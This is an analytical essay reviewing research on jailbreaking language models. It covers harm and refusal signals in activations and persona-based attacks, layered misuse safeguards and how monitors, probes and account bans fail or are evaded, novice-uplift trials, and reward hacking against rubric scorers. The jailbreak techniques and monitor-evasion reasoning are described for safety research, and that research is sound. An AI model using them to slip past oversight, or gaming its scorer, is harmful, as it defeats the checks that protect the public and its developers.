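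Part of the post is also out of date for the best-defended models, since its examples are mostly what the author calls cheap tricks, such as encodings, translation and role-play. Rewording a request still works against these models, but usually only when the attacker tailors the wording to that request or searches for wording that succeeds.

The premise about incentives is weaker than it looks, because companies have an incentive to keep harmful answers from reaching users, and a filter may do this more cheaply than better training. So a company whose underlying model can be jailbroken may not have done everything it could to teach the model the rule.

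### Whether jailbroken models recognise harm

A model that helps with a disguised dangerous request may not recognise the danger, in which case its problem may be poor understanding, which greater ability could fix. But if it recognises the danger and helps anyway, it has the information it needs to follow the rule and isn't acting on it. The post asserts that models do recognise the danger, mainly on the grounds that they were trained on so much human writing. Other researchers have looked for evidence inside the models.

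Their usual method starts with activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. The researchers average a model's activations over many harmful requests and subtract the average over harmless ones:

v = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless).

The result is a direction, v, in activation space. The further a new request's activations lie along v, the more strongly the model seems to represent the request as harmful.

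*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024) applied this method to four small open-weight models and found evidence against the post's premise. In most models, successful jailbreaks clearly weakened the harm signal, but the jailbreaks that weakened it most were not the most successful. One jailbreak that gave the model a villainous role hardly weakened the signal in Qwen 14B, yet succeeded 97% of the time.

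These measurements may reflect the decision to refuse as well as the recognition of harm. Ball and colleagues took their main measurement at the marker that ends the user's turn. According to *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, models register harm mainly at the last token of the user's own text, and the decision to refuse forms at the markers after it. When Ball and colleagues averaged over the whole prompt instead, the weakening was smaller in three of the four models.

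*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports an experiment that separates a model's harm signal from its refusal signal. The researchers followed a harmless request with a question about whether it could cause harm, worded so that "yes" would sound like agreeing to help and "no" like refusing. Strengthening the harm signal changed the model's answer from no to yes. Strengthening the refusal signal generally left the answer at no, so that signal did not change the model's judgement of harm.

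After separating the signals, the researchers found that some jailbreaks suppress refusal while leaving much of the harm signal in place. They also used the harm signal as a filter on the open-weight model Qwen2, where it correctly classified 75% of successful persuasion attacks, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model built to detect harmful content.

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the answer depends on the type of attack. It measured both signals in Llama 3.1 8B during successful jailbreaks, at the prompt and then over the first 32 tokens of the response.

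| Attack | Harm signal at the prompt | Refusal signal at the prompt | Both signals during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona framing | Present | Suppressed | Strong |
| Repeated rewriting | Suppressed | Present | Strong |
| Disguise as code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

Persona framing fits the post's premise best, since the model detects the harm before it begins to answer. Repeated rewriting, the only adaptive attack of the three, fits less well because the attacker seems to find wording that the model doesn't detect as harmful until it is already writing the answer. The refusal signal was present in these cases and the model still complied, so neither the harm signal nor the refusal signal fully determines what a model does.

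The signals during the answer should be interpreted with caution, because Chua and colleagues derived that harm direction by comparing harmful answers with harmless ones. It may therefore track whether a text is about a dangerous subject, rather than whether the model should be writing it. Their training experiment is better evidence that the information is usable. When they trained the model to activate the harm and refusal signals together, the average success rate of four attacks fell by a factor of 4.67. A second model improved about as much, and neither became more likely to refuse harmless requests.

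Yong and Bach found that in more than 85% of the cases where a model reasoned its way into complying, it had correctly noted in its reasoning that the request was harmful or illegal. When asked directly whether the same requests were safe, three of the models classified 95–99% of them correctly.

The premise that models recognise the harm is well supported for some failures, but not for jailbreaks in general. All the measurements come from open-weight models, which are less well defended than systems such as Fable 5.

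It is also unclear whether a model has many separate stand-ins or one weakness that many jailbreaks exploit. Ball and colleagues computed how each type of jailbreak shifted a model's activations, then subtracted that shift while the model answered other jailbreaks that had previously worked. On average, at most 14% of them still succeeded, compared with 57–71% after subtracting a random shift of the same size. This suggests that different jailbreaks share a mechanism, but Kirch and colleagues' probes often failed on new types of attack, which suggests they don't. If there is one shared weakness, a single repair could stop many more jailbreaks than the post's picture of endless patching implies.

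### False stories and invented excuses

In the comments on the post, the reader who called models "suckers" saw their gullibility as a good sign. The reader argued that a false story that seems to justify helping could only work on something that had already absorbed human morality, because the story appeals to moral reasons.

Another reader replied that we would call a person unethical if someone talked them into murder, without threats or rewards, while they fully understood that it was wrong. This reader also doubted that most jailbreaks work through false beliefs, since some are strings of nonsense. The first reader didn't know how common each kind was, and acknowledged that paraphrasing a carefully tuned jailbreak usually makes it much less effective. This counts against the gullibility explanation, because a model that is fooled by a story should also be fooled by the same story in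 slightly different words.

Deception is a less plausible explanation for the compliance of Yong and Bach's models, because nobody had lied to them. Given a plain request for help with card theft, one model wrote that the user might be a security professional, and then complied. To test whether such excuses affected compliance, the researchers stopped the model at each one and had it write a different sentence. The original excuses raised the researchers' measure of compliance by 3.1 and lowered the harm signal by 2.9 on average, while the replacements changed both by 0.2 or less.

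In a person, this would look more like rationalisation than gullibility. The excuse seems to affect whether the model complies, which suggests that the model's sense of harm does influence its behaviour. But a rule gives little protection if the model can invent facts that would justify an exception.

### The aligned assistant that is easily displaced

The same reader's deeper objection was that it is a mistake to ask whether a language model is aligned, because a model can produce many characters and only a character has anything like values. The reader compared the question to asking whether the human race is left-handed. When a jailbreak gets the model to play an amoral character, the default assistant may still be aligned, but it is no longer answering.

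*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) develops a similar view. It compares a language model to an author who has learned from pre-training to write many characters. Post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, it makes sense to attribute beliefs and values to the Assistant, as one would to a character in a novel, but not necessarily to the model that writes it. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this account is, and in particular whether the underlying model has some agency of its own, in which case aligning the Assistant wouldn't be enough.

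In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this default character in three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play up to 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded its average activations in each. The difference between the default assistant's average and the average of the roles gave a direction they call the Assistant Axis. A model's position along this axis indicates how close the model is to its usual character.

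Jailbreaks that assigned the model a harmful persona succeeded 65.3–88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5–4.5% for the same kinds of harmful question without a persona. The models gave fewer harmful answers when Lu and colleagues pushed them towards the assistant end of the axis. They usually still engaged with the question but steered it towards something harmless.

In another test, the researchers gave Qwen 3 32B a role and then asked a harmful question. The model very rarely gave harmful answers when the first exchange had left it near the assistant end, which supports the claim that the default character is fairly well aligned. The role mattered when the model was further away. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

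Lu and colleagues then tried to keep the model in character by "activation capping". Let h be the activations at one layer of the network, v the Assistant Axis at unit length, and τ the lowest position allowed. At each token, the method replaces h with

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position along the axis. If the position is above τ, the second term is zero and nothing changes. If it is below, the formula adds just enough of v to bring it back to τ. Applied to a band of layers in Qwen and Llama, this cut harmful answers to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% without reducing performance on four ability tests.

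Cutting the original success rates by 60% would still leave them at roughly 26–35%, far above the rates without a jailbreak. Either the cap was too loose or displacement along this axis is only part of the reason these attacks work. The models were also not among the most capable and did not reason before answering. Role-play was one of the fixed disguises that almost never worked on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, so their default character is probably much harder to displace.

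Defending the post in the comments, Andreoletti accepted that alignment makes more sense as a property of characters, but replied that the safety of the whole model is what matters. Alignment by default would then have to mean both that it is easy to train an aligned character and that it is easy to make this character dominant, even when someone tries to displace it. Andreoletti considers jailbreaks strong evidence against the second claim and weak evidence against the first, because some jailbreaks work without changing the character. The reader who raised the objection agreed about the second claim.

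This exchange narrows the disagreement considerably. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training ties a model only loosely to its default character, which supports Andreoletti on dominance, at least for the models they tested. But their conclusion also gives developers a more specific task than teaching values from scratch. The model already has the character they want, and the difficulty is keeping it in place.

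### What solving jailbreaks would show

The post concedes in a footnote that a solution to jailbreaks would be some, but only weak, evidence that alignment is easy. Solving a problem after years of trial and error is different from solving it easily.

Whether this is right depends partly on what counts as a solution. If a solution requires that no input can jailbreak the model, there may never be one. *Eliciting bad contexts* includes the objection that enough optimisation of the input can make a language model say almost anything. By one estimate, an attacker who can freely set the internal representation of a single token can dictate about 124 tokens of output half the time. Ordinary users can't do this, and attacks through text are weaker. A commenter on the LessWrong post observed that cryptography can also be defeated by certain inputs, such as the correct password, but is secure because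 they are too hard to find. By that standard, jailbreaks are solved once they are too hard to find.

The concession also runs together two quantities, which an example with invented probabilities can separate.

| Outcome | Chance if alignment is easy | Chance if alignment is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Developers solve jailbreaks quickly | 70% | 10% |
| Developers solve them after years | 20% | 15% |
| Developers never solve them | 10% | 75% |

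In this example, a quick solution to jailbreaks would have been seven times as likely if alignment were easy as if it were hard. A late solution is only a third more likely, so the history as a whole would be weak evidence that alignment is easy, as the post says. But developers already know that they didn't solve jailbreaks quickly. Given that, the chance of a solution is two in three if alignment is easy (20 out of 30) and one in six if it is hard (15 out of 90). Someone who has already become more pessimistic because of the long struggle should therefore treat a solution as fairly strong evidence that alignment is easy, since it is four times as likely in that case.

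Stopping jailbreaks with better filters would show little about what the model had learned. Patching each new attack would be consistent with the post's claim that models learn stand-ins for the intended rule. A general method that also stopped unfamiliar attacks would be much better evidence that models can learn the rule itself.

*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) reports evidence for this argument. The method aims to make a model's activations on a disguised request match those on the plain one, so that the model responds to both the same way. The researchers trained a separate automated attacker from scratch against each of five open-weight models.

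| Model | Adaptive success before | Adaptive success after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 14% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 88% | 33% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97% | 0% |

Before the training, fixed attacks on GPT-OSS-20B succeeded only 12.2% of the time, about 82 percentage points less often than adaptive ones. Afterwards, fixed attacks succeeded 4.5% of the time and the adaptive attacker did no better. The model seems to have already been able to handle plain requests, and mainly needed to treat disguised ones the same way. If so, it had learned the intended rule but applied it unevenly. But the adaptive attacker was a single kind of program, and Nasr and colleagues broke many defences that had also looked nearly perfect in their developers' own tests.

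A successful jailbreak produces a harmful answer that people can read, so developers can find the failure, train against it and test again. Even a general solution to jailbreaks would depend partly on this advantage, which other alignment problems may lack. If a model learned a stand-in for some other rule, and the stand-in failed only in situations that developers couldn't recognise or safely reproduce, they would have much less to learn from.

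## Whether the remaining vulnerability matters for misuse

A jailbreak may expose a real flaw in safety training and still do little harm, and the separate-problem reading relies on this possibility. Whether layered safeguards can keep misuse tolerable depends largely on how much help an attacker needs and how likely the company is to notice the attacker collecting that help.

### Preventing catastrophes without robust models

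In December 2023 Aidan O'Gara argued in a LessWrong post that more robust models could help prevent catastrophic misuse. Attacks still got past models' trained refusals, and future models might know enough to help with a biological weapon. O'Gara recommended other defences too, but doubted that monitoring could make up for models that lack robustness, because a monitor is usually another AI model that an attacker can fool. Researchers had already found ways around all ten of the published methods they examined for detecting adversarial inputs.

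Ryan Greenblatt (2024), in *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs*, replied that companies could probably prevent such catastrophes with models no more robust than GPT-4 and Claude 2, which were then among the leading models. Greenblatt imagines a small group of would-be terrorists who aren't top experts and need at least hundreds of answers, much as if they had hired an adviser for many hours. The company would defend against them in several ways:

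- It leaves dangerous biology out of its main model's training data, and offers a separate biology model only to customers who prove their identity.
- Several AI monitors check the exchanges with that model. They are built differently, and some see only part of an exchange, so that one trick is less likely to fool them all.
- Human experts read the most suspicious exchanges. They ban anyone who is seeking a weapon or trying to jailbreak the model, and report suspected terrorists to the FBI.

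An adaptive attacker normally learns from failed attempts. Under this plan a failed attempt can lead to a ban or a criminal investigation, so the attacker can't safely make many. Attackers could still practise on a replica made from other models and hope that their successful attacks also work on the real system. Greenblatt wants the company's own testers to try this. The system would pass if a team of biologists and jailbreaking experts had a very high chance of being detected when sending about 50 varied weapons queries.

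The monitors don't have to be very reliable. Suppose the experts can read only the most suspicious 0.1% of exchanges, and a competent attacker's query has just a 5% chance of being among them. If the attacker needs 100 answers, the formula for repeated tries now works in the defender's favour. The chance of catching at least one query is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. The same formula gives these values for other cases:

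| Queries the attacker needs | Chance of detection at 5% per query | Chance of detection at 1% per query |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 30 | 79% | 26% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 63% |

Greenblatt acknowledges that a few very good answers, perhaps 1 to 30, might be enough to be dangerous, but doubts that this kind of use would help much. Greenblatt still says it "might be a crux", and the table shows why, since an attacker making 10 queries would more likely than not escape.

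The calculation also assumes that each query gives the monitors a separate chance to catch the attacker, but a universal jailbreak may fool the same monitors every time. An average detection rate of 5% could mean that half of all attackers have a 10% chance of being caught on each query, while the other half use a jailbreak the monitors never flag. Over 100 queries, the company would catch nearly everyone in the first half and nobody in the second. This is a version of O'Gara's worry about monitors, and using differently built monitors only partly addresses it.

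Even a 99.4% detection rate is too low if many people try. With 200 independent attackers, the chance that at least one would finish undetected is about 70%. Greenblatt proposes tracking how many people try. If the FBI had more than three open investigations into attempts to build bioweapons with the company's models, the company would have to close the biology service or make its monitoring much more reliable.

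Greenblatt thinks a company can miss more harmful queries when the risk is cybercrime. Thousands of people already hack for pay, so a model that isn't far better than they are does harm mainly by making hacking cheaper. A company that wanted to keep the damage below $100 million might be able to tolerate up to 100,000 harmful queries. But it can't easily move cyber skills into a separate model, and it may not be able to check every customer's identity.

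The cybercrime argument has held up less well than the biology argument. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5, a less restricted version of Fable 5 for selected partners, as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. One answer from such a model could do more damage than thousands of routine ones if it revealed an unknown flaw in widely used software.

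A commenter on Greenblatt's post expected this problem in general once models surpass human experts, because a handful of answers may then be dangerous and governments that could otherwise hire experts have a reason to attack the model. The commenter supported Greenblatt's measures for the near term but was "somewhat gloomy" about whether they would keep working indefinitely. Someone suggested in reply that AI might have transformed the world by then, and that a person could screen every request to a narrow but dangerous system, such as one that designs proteins.

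Greenblatt and O'Gara disagree, but both think more robust models would make misuse notably easier to prevent. Both arguments also depend on the most dangerous models staying on the company's servers. Greenblatt must also assume that catastrophes take many queries and that a jailbreak that works on the model will not reliably work on every monitor.

### What layered safeguards do to an attacker

By 2026 the leading companies had built much of what Greenblatt described, though not the strict identity checks. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, assessed the results in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution about FAR.AI's leaderboard. He estimated that almost any single layer might stop 80% or more of attacks if a company builds it well, but that additional layers help less because they tend to fail on the same attacks. Two layers that each stop 80% of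 attacks would together let through 4% if they failed independently, but 20% if they failed on exactly the same attacks.

If a company could have only one layer of defense, Gleave would choose a monitor that reads both the model's reasoning and its answer. Attackers can usually get a model to help, but they have trouble stopping it from openly describing in its reasoning the harm it is about to do. Many developers also use probes, which need little extra compute because they reuse the model's own activations. However, an attack that changes those activations could defeat the probe and the model's refusal at once.

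Account bans are still weak. Anthropic doesn't allow people in China to open Claude accounts, yet Gleave says everyone he knows there has one, because resellers make new accounts easy to get. A required deposit of perhaps $500 would make each ban expensive without requiring anyone to show a passport. Until companies do something like this, Greenblatt's plan lacks a basic part, since a banned attacker can get another account for little money and keep trying.

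FAR.AI typically needs weeks to find a universal jailbreak for the best-defended models. An attacker who has one must use it sparingly, because a company that notices it can quickly retrain its filters, even though retraining the main model is slow and expensive. Gleave compares such a jailbreak to a "zero-day", a software flaw that its maker doesn't yet know about. A hacker may exploit one quietly against a few targets, but using it against millions gets it noticed and fixed. Detecting and blocking jailbreaks this way therefore limits mass misuse more than misuse by one careful group with a short list of questions.

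Gleave argued for much of a decade that attackers would keep the advantage. He now thinks that defenders with the right technology have it when an attacker wants detailed help over a long conversation. One reason is the number of layers of defense. The other is that such an attack has to achieve much more than an altered picture that fools a classifier, because the model has to understand the harmful aim and keep helping with it for thousands of tokens without triggering any monitor.

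This assessment is somewhat more credible because it reverses Gleave's earlier view. But it rests partly on private testing, since the public leaderboard left out adaptive attacks. It also describes what companies can do, and some haven't done it. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, the two models that did badly on the leaderboard, were much more robust on biology than on chemical, radiological, nuclear and explosives topics. Gleave thinks their developers could probably have protected the other areas too but put biology first.

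Attackers already use AI. Gleave cites Cambridge research that found the terrorist group Boko Haram uses language models to troubleshoot explosives and trains its members to jailbreak the models. Some of the group's other uses, such as planning logistics, were ordinary enough that Gleave wouldn't expect a model to refuse them. He also cites a case in which Google disrupted an attacker who had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit.

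### Models that anyone can download

None of this works for open-weight models, because someone who runs a model on their own computer has no account to lose and no company can monitor what they ask. Greenblatt acknowledges this and suggests not releasing the weights of models that would make bioweapons substantially easier to build, at least until society has strong enough defences. FAR.AI tests every leading open-weight model and has never needed more than a few hours to jailbreak one.

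In the short term, Gleave is most optimistic about leaving dangerous material out of the pre-training data, which OpenAI did for its open-weight model gpt-oss. An attacker could train the model on the missing material, but this would cost far more than removing its refusals. Few developers do this filtering, partly because pre-training is by far the most expensive stage and they don't want to risk disrupting it.

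Jailbreaking a closed model also adds nothing if a freely available open-weight model gives equally good help, because an attacker can use whichever model is easiest. Better safeguards on closed models would then mainly push attackers towards open ones. Gleave expects this to happen if all US developers adopt the best current defences. Closed-model safeguards therefore mainly limit access to abilities that open models don't yet have.

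### Whether jailbroken answers are still useful

A jailbreak might do less harm if it also made the model worse at its task. Gleave mentions a study from ETH Zurich that gave some evidence of this effect. Researchers trained models to refuse mathematics questions and then jailbroke them, and the models' accuracy fell by as much as 92%.

Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic tested 28 jailbreaks, and their results suggest that this protection is disappearing. On five multiple-choice tests in science and biology, the jailbreaks lowered Haiku 4.5's normal score by an average of 33.1% (20.4 percentage points) and Opus 4.6's by 7.7% (7.1 points). Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had attacked deployed safeguards.

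An attacker cares about the ability that remains after a jailbreak, and jailbroken Opus 4.6 outscored unjailbroken Sonnet 4.5 on all five tests. The average performance loss may also overstate the protection, because an attacker can choose the jailbreak that does the least damage. The strongest jailbreak reduced Opus 4.6's performance by only 2%. It also got 92–100% of 25 harmful biology requests past the classifiers on the three models that Anthropic protects with them. But classifiers are only one layer of defense, and finding such a jailbreak takes an automated search, with repeated queries that account monitoring might flag.

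The evidence for long projects is less clear. Jailbreaks reduced performance more on the test that needed the most reasoning (21.8% on average across the models) than on the one that needed the least (12.0%). In a preliminary experiment where the model worked as an agent, some of the jailbreaks reduced performance by 40% on average. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking for each combination of jailbreak and test and used the correct answers to pick the best, which would be harder for a novice who didn't have them. Still, they advise developers not to rely on this degradation when arguing that a model is safe to release, which seems right given how quickly the loss has shrunk.

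### What people can do with the help

Accurate answers may not be enough for someone with no laboratory experience. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions to work without instruction on tasks that resemble parts of making a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

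In the group with AI, 5.2% completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without it, a difference of one person. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and the AI users came to see the models as less helpful during the study. The companies' safety classifiers were off, so a jailbreak that only got past those filters would have given these participants little extra help.

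The trial does not rule out a moderate benefit. So few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group also tended to get further through each task. When Hong and colleagues combined the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst-case risk from leading models.

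Novices benefited far more when they could do the work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Participants in both studies could use models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so the difference in benefit probably comes mostly from the tasks, since language models could supply knowledge but not manual skill.

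Two other results from Zhang and colleagues are less reassuring. The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, so people who learn to use the models well should benefit more. And 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be used for harm as well as for legitimate purposes, despite the safeguards, so jailbreak resistance evidently made little difference for much of this information.

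Newer models are better, but no one has yet published a laboratory trial of them as large as Hong and colleagues'. *RSP Evaluations*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports a trial in which participants used AI to write virology protocols. Those with Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those with Opus 4.6, and nobody produced a complete protocol. Participants with the older Opus 4.5 had averaged 5.6 errors, fewer than those with Opus 4.6, so the improvement isn't steady and some of the differences may be noise.

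The concern has also moved from novices to more capable groups. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 falls short of its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It believes that without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers, who may already have the laboratory skills that Hong and colleagues' participants lacked. Fable 5 uses the same underlying model, and only its safeguards keep that help from the public, so a universal jailbreak would matter more than it did in 2025.

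### The withdrawal of Fable 5

On June 12, 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government barred foreigners from using them. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order gave no specific details of the security concern. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that the government was worried about the models' cyber abilities. Amazon researchers had reportedly found a jailbreak that let Fable 5 search for software vulnerabilities, which its safeguards were supposed to prevent. The government had some reason to worry, since Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, and Anthropic describes Mythos 5's cyber abilities as exceptional.

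Anthropic replied that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. It found that less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating an exploit, but every model Anthropic tried could do the same, even the much weaker Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had set its filters to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin. In its view, the jailbreak had unlocked some of these requests but not the dangerous abilities the filters were meant to block.

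Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but an outside expert who read the report agreed. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and says Anthropic did not pay her, described the behaviour as the model working as intended for cyber defence. In an article that Willison (2026) quotes, she explains that the researchers used code with publicly known flaws and code in which they had planted flaws. She argues that removing the ability they used would make a model worse at repairing software.

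The comparison with weaker models shows that the demonstrated results were not dangerous, but it can't fully settle what else the technique might have made possible. Known and planted flaws are a poor test of whether a jailbroken Fable 5 would find flaws that no other model can. Better evidence comes from Anthropic's report that government and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

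The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming. A high block rate against one known technique is a static result, and is weak evidence of how the classifier will perform against the next one. Anthropic considers it probably impossible to stop every jailbreak, and aims instead to detect universal jailbreaks quickly and make them very difficult to develop. For this purpose it now keeps data from Fable 5 users for 30 days.

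### Grading jailbreaks by severity

The dispute would have been easier to settle if the two sides had agreed on what makes a jailbreak serious. Early in July 2026, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Anthropic proposes to add up scores for four properties:

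| Property | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker can do more than existing tools allow |
| Breadth | The same technique works for many tasks and targets |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning the technique into an attack takes little effort or skill |
| Discoverability | Attackers can easily find or obtain the technique |

A jailbreak with no capability gain gets a 0 overall, whatever its other scores. Based on Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, Fable 5 would seem to score 0 or close to it. Assessors can raise the calculated level if they think it understates the danger, but they cannot lower it.

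Attack success rates leave out most of what this scale measures. On discoverability, a static attack that works on a dangerous request would score high because anyone can copy it, whereas an adaptive attack that took specialists months would score zero. Under the scale, replacing easy static successes with difficult adaptive ones is real progress, even if the final success rate stays the same. But because the scores are added up, a jailbreak that only a government could find gets a lower total, even though a government may be the attacker best able to use it. Assessors would have to correct for this by using their power to raise the level.

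Capability gain also depends on the date. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak leads a model to Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software, made public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious then, but every scanner now detects the flaw, so the same output scores zero. *AI safety is not a model property* recommends a similar comparison with existing tools, which it calls marginal risk. This comparison is right for deciding whether to withdraw one model. But as ordinary models improve, the total danger can grow even if each new jailbreak adds little to what attackers already have.

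### Which harms the safeguards can contain

The claim that adaptive jailbreaks do little harm is strongest for novices trying to make a biological weapon with help from a well-defended closed model. They would need a lot of help over a long period, and would probably struggle in the laboratory even if they got it. Companies can also refuse a wide range of biology questions because few customers need the answers. When Gleave asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, the system treated it as a biology question and passed it to a weaker model.

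In cybersecurity, the same caution would block much of the programming work that companies sell. It can also hurt defenders. After an OpenAI test agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, investigators had to turn to an open-weight model because closed ones refused to help analyse the attack. Gleave therefore expects some misuse to get through, so the damage depends heavily on how fast people repair their software. Some hospitals take more than a year to update their systems. Layered safeguards can give them more time, but attacks that get through can still do harm.

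The claim is also weak when applied to governments and other well-resourced groups. They can spend weeks on a jailbreak, save it for a few important questions and replace the accounts they lose. Gleave doesn't think even the best current safeguards are enough against them.

Other harms are complete as soon as the model answers, so a defence that relies on catching one query in a hundred comes too late. *AI safety is not a model property* makes an exception to its general argument for AI-generated child sexual abuse material, because the material is harmful whatever anyone does with it. Monitoring may still help identify the user afterwards, but only a refusal or a filter can prevent the harm. For these requests the attack success rate almost directly measures the damage, so an adaptive rate of even a few per cent is a serious failure.

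## Whether robustness matters when no person is attacking

Filters and account bans protect against people who misuse a model, but they don't help if the model's training goes wrong. FAR.AI's essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that poor robustness could also make training go wrong. It points out that most plans for aligning a powerful AI system use other AI models to train or check it. If those models make exploitable mistakes, the powerful system could end up misaligned without anyone attacking it.

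### Training against a scorer

People can't rate every answer a model gives during training, so developers often train a second model to predict human ratings and use it to grade the main model's answers. If this scorer overrates some kind of bad answer, training makes that kind more likely. The algorithm that adjusts the weights can therefore act as the attacker, even if neither model has this as a goal.

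The argument also requires that scorers have serious errors and that training finds them. On the first point, FAR.AI knew of no machine learning system for a non-trivial task that had withstood a well-resourced attack. Its main example of a vulnerable system was KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Researchers trained an opponent with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and the opponent won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of the program.

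Finding the errors also took little skill. An opponent that started from random play was winning decisively after as little as 0.3% of KataGo's training time. But KataGo stayed fixed while its opponent trained, whereas a developer can update a scorer.

FAR.AI considered the risk high when a model trains directly against a learned scorer. It considered the risk lower for models that only copy human demonstrations, since they have no score to raise, and for tools that only inspect a finished model. But an inspection can become a training signal if developers adjust the training and try again whenever a model fails.

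The essay expressed less concern about attacks on the main system, since an aligned system that someone can trick isn't necessarily dangerous. On this argument, jailbreaks of chat assistants matter partly because they suggest how robust similar models would be as scorers.

### When the highest score goes to a bad answer

Suppose the true quality of a model's answers is spread evenly between 0 and 9, and a scorer rates 99.9% of them correctly. The remaining 1 in 1,000 contain a confident claim that everything was checked, and the scorer gives them 10 although their true quality is only 2. If training generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, it keeps a misjudged answer whenever at least one is present, which has probability 1 − 0.999^n.

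| Answers searched | Chance that a misjudged answer wins | Average score of the winner | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 9.0 | 8.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.6 | 4.6 |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 10.0 | 2.0 |

A brief search for high-scoring answers nearly doubles the quality of the answer chosen. With more searching, the score keeps rising but the quality falls, until the highest-scoring answer is worse than one picked at random. Testing the scorer on a few hundred random answers would probably reveal nothing wrong. This resembles the gap between static and adaptive attacks, except that the training algorithm does the searching instead of an attacker.

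*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a scorer's rating as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. Reward hacking, or earning a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading, occurs when training increases the bias but does not improve quality. In the example, the bias is 8 points for the rare misjudged answers and zero for the rest.

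Real training adjusts the model's weights instead of picking from a list, but the alignment researcher Leo Gao and colleagues found that the two methods give comparable results, with the same turning point. *RubricArmor* (2026) summarises their work as showing that training against a learned scorer beyond a certain point lowers the rating from a better, "gold" scorer.

### What happens with real scorers

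In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small open-weight model to answer medical and science questions. A scorer checked each answer against a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain. Every 25 training steps, the researchers asked three stronger models whether the answers met the criteria that the scorer had just started to credit.

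With GPT-4o-mini as the scorer, the share of new credits that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a better scorer, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak scorer improved until step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Larger models trained with the weak scorer showed the same pattern, so making the main model more capable didn't solve the problem.

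*OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a case much like the invented example. During training, a model increasingly wrote that its answers satisfied the rubric, even when they left out the derivation or explanation the question required. Stricter regrading lowered the average score from 0.83 to 0.42.

A more robust scorer can't fix a bad rubric, however. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports a case in which a rubric-based scorer preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without the rubric preferred the original model's on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric's weight was on things an answer should mention, and training had produced longer answers with more claims and more factual errors. Even a scorer that applied such a rubric perfectly could reward worse answers, because the rubric doesn't specify what the developer wants.

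### An AI's own values as the scorer

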